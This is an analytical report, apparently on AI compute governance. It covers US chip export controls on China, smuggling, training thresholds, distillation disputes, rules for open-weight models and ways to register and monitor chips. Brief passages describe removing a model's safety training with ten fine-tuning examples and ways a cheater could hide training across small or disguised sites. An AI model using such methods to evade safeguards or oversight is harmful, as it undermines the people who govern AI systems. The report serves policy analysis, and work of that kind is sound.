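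Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in guidance that their foreign subsidiaries need a licence to buy advanced chips wherever they operate (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Renting the chips remained largely legal until November 19, when a new rule took effect. BIS said the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

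*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the rule requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in US export law. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That many H100s can run 31 copies of Kimi K3 for thousands of users, but they would need about a year for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and about 50 years for one as large as Grok 4's. The rule therefore restricts training far more than small-scale use.

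The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. A company might be able to rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. This would work well enough for serving customers but poorly for a large training run, in which the chips constantly exchange data.

The rule also covers chips sold years ago if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat gives a data centre good reason to comply if it depends on buying Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less reason if it is content with its old ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about these earlier arrangements are open to legal challenge.

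To make smuggling harder, the rule requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also formally abolishes most of a January 2025 rule that would have limited chip sales worldwide and controlled the export of some closed model weights.

### Signs that developers are short of chips

Moonshot paused new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). When the company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its service in October, subscribers complained that they reached their usage limits after a few complex tasks. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes a test in which one developer found that the old subscription bought 1.94 times as much use as the new one.

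Rationing alone doesn't prove that export controls are responsible. Huxiu puts China's use of language models in June at about 500 trillion tokens a day, almost four times as much as six months earlier, and any supplier would struggle with such growth. H100s were also hard to rent in the West in 2026. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cited reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, often in badly run data centres, so part of the problem, at least in 2025, was that chips had gone to operators who used them poorly.

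The evidence about training is more direct. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and The Business Times' sources say it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.ai had hoped to finish its next large model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Both accounts are predictions from unnamed people. The companies also have an interest in how damaging the rule looks, although it isn't obvious whether they gain more by exaggerating the harm or hiding it.

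A longer interval between releases would widen the gap between open and closed models. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models at release. If each new model also started two months behind, the lag would average five months and peak at eight with a release every six months, or average eight and peak at 14 with a release every 12 months. Other developers would close some of the gap, so the real effect should be smaller. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

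Chips only partly explain the delays. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation of their models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to make up for limits on chips (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). If so, chip controls and protection against distillation work better together, because each blocks a way around the other.

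The remote-access rule also seems to have moved chips from one group of users to another. Within a week, The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Rents for Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as one would expect if Chinese customers left the market, though other things may have contributed. Lower rents help everyone who is still allowed to rent, including people who want to misuse an open model.

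### Smuggling and Chinese production

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. One starts from chips that court documents and journalists say went missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sells.

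The interval is wide mostly because it is uncertain how much smuggling goes undetected. Known allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, and journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it had bought.

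Trade records also suggest this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities.

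Smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, but about a third of China's. A seller could therefore control almost all of its sales, and the remainder could still make a large difference to the buyer. Black-market prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, so for a well-funded company, the controls have worked partly by making chips more expensive.

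China's own chips come mainly from Huawei. In 2025 the US commerce secretary told Congress that the company would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000, so official estimates of a rival's output can be badly wrong. Many of the 800,000 contained foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and a shell company had illegally ordered more than two million chips for it from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

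| Source or user | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 |
| All AI chips in China, end of 2025 | About 2 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. It is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China then makes would raise that share to only 11%.

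These estimates suggest that Huawei won't catch up with Nvidia this decade, but its chips still matter for running models. Most of them have 128 gigabytes of memory, so 16 can comfortably hold Kimi K3, and 1.5 million can hold more than 90,000 copies. Huawei's newest design may match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, which often determines the cost of running a model. On paper, a year's output could also support five training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, though Huawei's less mature software would reduce that number.

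Controls also encourage China to make more chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to hurt in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But Beijing has itself limited H200 imports, so it would probably want its own chip industry even without the controls.

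### How much delay a shortage buys

Better methods let a developer do more with the same chips, so a shortage delays a model rather than ruling it out. Suppose that a developer's effective computing power, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor *G* each year. If a control leaves the developer with 1/*k* of the chips it would otherwise have, it reaches a given level later by

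delay in years = ln(*k*) ÷ ln(*G*)

If methods improve threefold a year and the developer's chips don't increase, *G* is 3. If its chips also increase 2.5-fold a year, roughly as fast as worldwide sales, *G* is 7.5.

| Share of chips left | Delay if only methods improve | Delay if chips also grow |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 4 months |
| A fifth | 18 months | 10 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 14 months |

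Chip stocks grow so fast that taking away nine-tenths of a developer's chips delays it by only 14 months if the remainder keeps growing at the usual pace. A control that stops growth altogether has a larger effect, because the gap with unrestricted developers then widens every year. Progress that takes an unrestricted developer 12 months would take a developer with a fixed stock of chips 22 months.

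The evidence suggests that factors other than computing power also matter, but the formula leaves them out. China's two million H100-equivalents are spread over many companies, while OpenAI alone used 1.7 million. If the leading Chinese developers each had a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the formula would put them more than a year behind, but most measurements put them three to ten months behind. They probably made up the difference by renting chips abroad, distilling from American models and learning from published research. The new rule and the crackdown on distillation restrict the first two, so future shortages may delay them more than past ones did.

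There is also a limit to how much chip controls against China can slow open models in general. The best American open model trails Moonshot's by about three months on Raschka's index. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, American developers would pass Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three months at their current pace. Open models would then lag about three months further behind than they do today. That delay would help defenders who are close to finishing their repairs, but it is a small gain for such a large intervention.

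### What the lag might have been without controls

Critics argue that the controls have brought governments large drawbacks and very little benefit, pointing out that Chinese open models stayed close to the frontier through four years of restrictions. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had badly damaged China's chip industry without seriously slowing improvements in its models.

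Supporters reply that the gap would have been smaller without controls, or that China might be ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The amount Chinese companies paid for slower chips gives some idea of what the controls cost them. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which together had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. The same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each, a price that appears in several smuggling cases.

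Those extra 500,000 H100-equivalents would have raised China's total at the end of 2025 by about a quarter. By the formula above, that would have shortened the lag by little more than a month. Companies would surely have bought more if faster chips had been legal, and doubling the total would have shortened the lag by about four months, which is close to all of it on some measures. The controls could therefore account for anywhere from very little of the lag to most of it.

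Nobody can estimate the effect of the controls much better than this, because we can't observe how China would have done if it could buy chips freely. The controls also changed repeatedly, and restricted chips kept reaching China despite them. A lack of money may also have limited Chinese developers more than Liang suggests. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. American developers of open models could buy chips freely and still trail Moonshot. This comparison is imperfect because the American companies with the most chips mostly keep their best models closed, but it shows that access to chips doesn't by itself produce the best open model.

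The case is stronger for controls on the machines that make chips. In 2019 the Dutch government, under US pressure, blocked the sale of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. These machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. AI Frontiers argues that without the block, SMIC would have bought many more and might now be second only to TSMC. That is also a guess about what would have happened, but the mechanism is clear. Epoch AI expects SMIC's chips to have about half the transistor density of TSMC's until at least 2030. The machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips, since each weighs 165 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to run.

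### A worldwide production cap

All of these controls restrict particular buyers. Factories still make as many chips as they can sell, and the chips that China doesn't get go to someone else. Even the January 2026 rule's limit on H200s, which ties China's share to US sales, doesn't cap the total. A worldwide cap would restrict everyone's supply, but nobody has tried one, so any estimate of its effects relies on arithmetic and analogy.

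If chipmakers sell about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as recent growth implies, the world will have roughly 52 million at the end of the year. Suppose a treaty then froze production at 32 million a year and 9% of chips failed each year. The stock would reach about 127 million after three years. Without the treaty, if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach more than 900 million. The freeze would prevent 86% of the computing power that would otherwise exist, but the world would still have more than twice as much as when the freeze began.

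A cap would have to limit computing power rather than the number of chips. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips of 2026 are each equivalent to about four H100s in computing power, and later generations will be faster. A limit of 5.9 million chips a year would let total computing power keep rising with each new design.

The clear advantage of a cap over limits on particular buyers is that smugglers would have far fewer new chips to divert. A cap would also slow both closed and open developers, so it wouldn't necessarily lengthen the lag between them. Defenders could still gain because each new level of capability would arrive later, giving them more time to repair software or install updates, though they would also have less computing power for that work.

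A cap on chip production would do little to prevent a single dangerous training run. A run the size of Grok 4's would need only 0.5% of one year's capped production, so a company or government could still gather enough chips unless other rules stopped it. Owners would also keep their old chips for longer, and better methods would continue to make every chip more useful.

A cap would be easiest to enforce where few companies make something essential, such as ASML's machines or high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's difficulties show that a shortage of one component can hold down the output of a large, well-financed manufacturer. But Huawei would have no reason to observe a cap that China hadn't signed, and it would gain ground on Nvidia every year that other companies observed it. China would be unlikely to sign a freeze that preserved an American lead of roughly seven to one in installed computing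 power.

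## What controls on new training runs and releases still achieve

Limits on training runs and releases help determine how capable the next downloadable model will be, though they can't remove models that people have already downloaded. A delay of a given length holds back more capability when models are improving faster.

### How much a year without stronger releases prevents

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold a year:

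2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

This extrapolation assumes that open models improve at the same pace as closed ones and trail them by four months, the average that Epoch AI measured in early 2026. The time horizon of open models would then be about 12.5 hours now, and another year of releases would raise it to about 125 hours, or three working weeks. If every developer stopped publishing stronger weights today, it would stay at about 12.5 hours unless people improved the existing models. A gain as large as DeepSeek's between V3 and R1, equivalent to about eight months of progress, would raise it to about 58 hours.

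A rule that delays releases prevents less than a complete halt. The table shows how long the tasks of the best open model would be, compared with what they would have been without the delay:

| Delay to every open release | If time horizons grow tenfold a year | If they grow threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 76% |
| 6 months | 32% | 58% |
| 12 months | 10% | 33% |

The second column matters because the current pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis of an earlier METR update, found that time horizons grew only about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

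Progress may also be slower outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to use because a computer can check the answers. Open models might also fall further behind, in which case a halt would prevent less improvement.

The ability to complete tasks ten times as long also doesn't mean a model can do ten times as much harm. A model that can work alone for three weeks could replace a team of hackers, but it couldn't do laboratory work for someone trying to make a pathogen.

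### Training thresholds and how they erode

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. A thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed would reach the lower threshold in about seven hours and the upper one in about a month. Nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues chose a low limit.

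Two open models from 2025 already exceed the treaty's training limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would bar developers from training another model on that scale, but people would still have these two. Both are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A fixed threshold also permits more capable models every year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP can match R1 about 15 months after R1's release. A run of that size could match the much larger Grok 4 in about 2031, or in 2028 if efficiency improves tenfold a year. These dates assume that small runs benefit from new methods as much as large ones do. Small runs may benefit less, in which case the dates would be later.

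Fine-tuning published weights takes little new computation. DeepSeek used about 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP to turn V3 into R1. If a rule counted only this computation, R1 would fall below a limit of 10^24 FLOP, although the finished model's total is well above it. A rule therefore has to count the computation used to train the starting weights or set a lower limit for further training.

Gomes describes a similar gap in EU law. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the original training computation, and the work on R1 added only about a fifth.

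Removing a model's safeguards can take very little data or money. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Because that model was closed and the researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, Gomes argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness. But OpenAI can screen the examples that customers send or shut the service down, and nobody can do either for a model that runs on its user's own computer.

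**Training across many sites.** Inspectors would find it easiest to check a few very large data centres, but a developer breaking a ban would avoid those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in under ten months, even if slow connections between them limited the chips to 20% of full speed. Governments might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

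The treaty would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored. A hundred of these clusters could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days if they ran at 40% of full speed and lost no time communicating with each other. Ordinary internet connections would make them much slower, but a cheater might accept the delay.

### Learning from closed models

A threshold counts the computation developers use for training, but not the computation behind data they take from other models. Developers can distil a closed model by training their own model on its answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that they can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. An open model can therefore gain some of the abilities of a closed model that took far more computation to train.

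Distillation is common and often legitimate, since companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns that month, according to Just Security.

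In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, which they described as the core of these companies' strategy. They said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

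At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used in the main training of V3. Such data can't replace that training, but a small amount can be valuable in later stages. In one project from the Reuters review that AsiaOne carried, Shanghai researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further.

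*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a small model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, improved after training on worked solutions from three closed models. The model solved 52% to 55% of a set of school-level mathematics problems, compared with 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. On harder problems, the worked solutions raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

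Some of the gain on the easier problems probably came from learning how to set out an answer, since the original model solved less than 1% of them. A larger model might learn more from the hard solutions. But the result fits *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), in which a developer at the AI company Zyphra wrote that distilled data mostly provides a starting point and the largest gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* likewise found that distillation can speed up progress in chosen skills, but that the campaigns Anthropic reported probably had mixed results.

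It isn't clear how many months distillation takes off the lag of open models behind closed ones. The US agencies say it significantly speeds up development, but give no figure. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well.

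The lag in AISI's computer security tests fell by two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026. If distillation caused the whole improvement, it saved roughly that much time. The true effect could be larger, because the lag might have grown without distillation, or smaller, because developers also made other advances.

Distillation alone is unlikely to put an open model ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying rivals mainly helps a developer catch up, and that overtaking them requires finding better methods or improving data faster than they do. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models found that the Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

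The US agencies recommend that AI developers look for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and share what they find. They also suggest subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could make the stolen data less useful, but customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers.

Hiding a model's reasoning also helps, but only partly. In *The Distillation Game*, summaries of the reasoning taught the small model less than the full text did, but still improved it. In October, Anthropic introduced further protections, including one that restricts customers from changing earlier parts of a conversation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Anthropic warned that developers might have to change legitimate software that edits conversations this way.

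These defences seem to have some effect, since they reportedly contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But they protect only answers that nobody has collected yet. Nobody can take back answers already collected, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can reuse useful ones after paying for them once.

### How current rules treat open releases

The US system is voluntary and focuses on cyberattacks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no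 mandatory licence for developing or publishing models.

The order doesn't mention open weights. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), citing three unnamed sources in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the exemption for them comes from the more detailed framework that officials showed companies in August. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Xinhua reported that the framework covers only American closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that companies may disagree with the government about which models those are.

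One reason to exempt open models from advance testing is that they are less capable than closed ones, so the government will usually have tested a similar closed model some months earlier. But advance testing matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate text or certain kinds of images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties.

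The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are open. For the largest open models, this is stricter than the American framework. But R1 and gpt-oss-120b are both below the threshold, and so are many smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. The Act also applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU.

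China's government encourages open release. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, concludes that the country has fully committed to open-source AI and that most of its developers publish their weights. Wide use leads people to improve the models, which attracts more users. AsiaOne reports that Beijing also encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly cover services for the Chinese public. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks as a precaution, but that was the company's own decision.

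### The case for open release

Open models give most countries access to AI that they could not build themselves. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which only 30 offer GPUs. China and the United States have nearly as many GPU-equipped cloud regions as the rest of the world combined. A university in a country with no GPU cloud regions can download a small model and adapt it to the local language without sending its data abroad.

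In 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese open models in response to distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Zhou reported in mid-October that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation.

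Opponents also argue that restrictions would move development elsewhere. An essay in Just Security predicts that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead more of the world to adopt Chinese models. This is probably right about a ban in the United States alone. The best American open model is about three months behind Moonshot's, so banning it would not lower the capability of the best downloadable model. American developers would lose users, and the ban would do little for safety.

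The argument is weaker against a joint restriction. If developers in both countries stopped publishing, the next strongest developers would need more than three months to catch up. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if only the United States halted all frontier development, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, whereas a joint halt might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These are rough guesses, but they suggest most of the benefit depends on both countries taking part.

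Neither the Chinese nor the American government has much reason to restrict open models first. China gains users and influence from them, and American officials don't want to leave the market to China. A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. For example, the two governments could agree to test every new open model above a certain level of ability and withhold only those that fail. Developers could still publish most models, and hospitals and universities would lose little.

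### When limits on training are no longer enough

Limits on training can prevent a catastrophe only if no existing model can cause one. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments have to control inference as well as training. They say the same of a model that could do a large part of AI research by itself, because it could find methods that make up for a lack of chips. Their proposed treaty focuses on training because inference controls would be more invasive.

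Controlling inference on a closed model mainly means supervising the company that runs it and preventing theft of the weights. If the weights are public, governments have to supervise everyone with enough chips to run the model. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 160,000 H100s for three months, but the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.4 fit on five H100s, so anyone could run it within the treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents. If a model of that size turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, the allowance would be too large.

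**Cyberattacks.** Open models seem closest to the turning point here. GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on a major browser, so a public model can already help people do serious harm. But the simulated networks in AISI's tests had no active defenders, and GLM-5.2 still got stuck partway through one of them. The tests don't show that an open model could disable a country's power or payment systems for long, though they don't rule it out for newer models.

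The evidence is weaker for **biological weapons**. The laboratory trial found that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners no clear benefit. Today's open models are more capable, and a skilled person might gain more from them than a beginner. The trial makes it less likely that the models of 2025 had crossed the line, but it doesn't settle whether those of late 2026 have.

**AI research.** If the extrapolation is right, a 12.5-hour time horizon would let an open model do many research tasks that now take a person a day. Automating much of AI research would also require choosing good experiments and having the chips to run them, so the owner of a small cluster could run such a model and still be unable to make rapid progress.

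Current evidence doesn't show that any open model has reached the turning point, but most of it is indirect. Epoch AI's index measures general ability, so it can't show how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. Tests of closed models should give the earliest warning, because open models usually reach the same level later. If a closed model reached the turning point in January 2027 and the lag stayed between three and ten months, an open model would follow between April and November. Governments would have to agree on a restriction and enforce it on developers in both countries before then. Waiting until a test showed that ability in a published model would be too late, because people would already have the weights.

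Once a dangerous model is widely available, limits on training would still be worth keeping because they would prevent even more dangerous models and slow the arrival of versions that run on cheaper hardware. But they would do nothing about the model people already had, so governments would also need some control over the chips that could run it.

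## How existing chips can be found and brought under control

Governments can still control chips because nobody can copy them. Chips are also expensive (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), and large numbers of them need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide. Few companies make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares AI chips with export-controlled nuclear equipment. Each type of that equipment has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. A few companies therefore hold most of the records of who first bought the chips.

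### Who owns the chips and where they are

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, starts from Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million more are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, still enough for several training runs the size of Grok 4's.

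Much less is known about which buildings the chips are in. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centres that hold about 15% of them, or three million. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so an intelligence agency could probably find many more.

Ownership records can also be wrong, because a smuggled chip usually has a legitimate first buyer listed, as Megaspeed's missing chips apparently did. The data end in 2025, and the stock of chips has probably more than doubled since then.

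### Finding data centres of different sizes

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, as much as roughly 8,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the cooling equipment is the best outward sign of a data centre. Smaller sites can use the same equipment as ordinary buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Time to train a model with 10^24 FLOP |
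|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site with its own power infrastructure | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

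The training times come from Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They also cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site in the first group, but visiting every site in the second would take a far larger organisation. A 100-chip site is also hard to identify by its electricity use, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much.

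The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish the size at which detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a more determined search might find smaller sites. Each generation of chips does more work per watt, so a 10-megawatt site can hold more computing power over time.

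These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide their chips. An owner could generate power on site or put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, so a steady 10-megawatt load isn't suspicious in itself. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. With chips running at 40% of full speed, a site with 10,000 would need about four years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and one with 100,000 would need about five months.

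*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips through the supply chain rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Tracking chips also helps when a developer spreads a training run across many small sites.

### Declaring chips and moving them to monitored sites

Article V of the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require each country, within 120 days, to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Each country would also submit a register listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days, announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval.

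Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, once inspectors had installed cameras and other monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into larger monitored facilities, but could keep using them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be too burdensome, since cloud customers already work this way.

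Domestic authorities would check the declarations against sales records from chip and server makers, and foreign inspectors could check samples of those records. They could also interview the technicians who build and maintain data centres, visit suspicious sites and reward informants. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to pay whistleblowers for credible information about chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

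The 120-day deadline looks too short, even by the treaty's own appendix. The appendix's timetable covers clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the rest. The largest sites hold most of the computing power, so the register would cover most of it early, but anyone who wanted to hide a small cluster would have plenty of time.

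The treaty also limits unmonitored clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. That is slightly too little to hold Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights, but enough for three copies of the smaller GLM-5.4.

Inspectors cannot tell from a register alone whether it lists every chip. They would have to reconstruct the starting total from records kept for other purposes, which is also the problem with old plutonium. This should be easier for AI chips, because they are only a few years old and most of the companies that sold them still exist.

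### Buying or destroying chips

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments pay owners to give up or move their chips, for example with subsidised electricity. The US constitution requires the government to compensate owners if it takes private property for public use. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying a million H100-equivalents would cost about $31 billion. The price would probably rise once owners knew that replacements were scarce.

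Like gun buybacks, a voluntary chip buyback would mainly attract owners who don't much need their chips. It could still help by removing chips that might later end up with someone more dangerous and by leaving fewer places to search.

The treaty would count broken chips as working until officials certified that they had been destroyed. Otherwise, an owner could report a chip as broken, repair it and use it in secret. Owners would also need permission to salvage parts. This would make it harder to keep old servers running, so the declared stock would shrink faster.

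### Checking who rents chips

The companies that use AI chips often do not own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 30% of the world total. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. A register of owners would therefore miss some of the most important users unless cloud providers also identified their customers.

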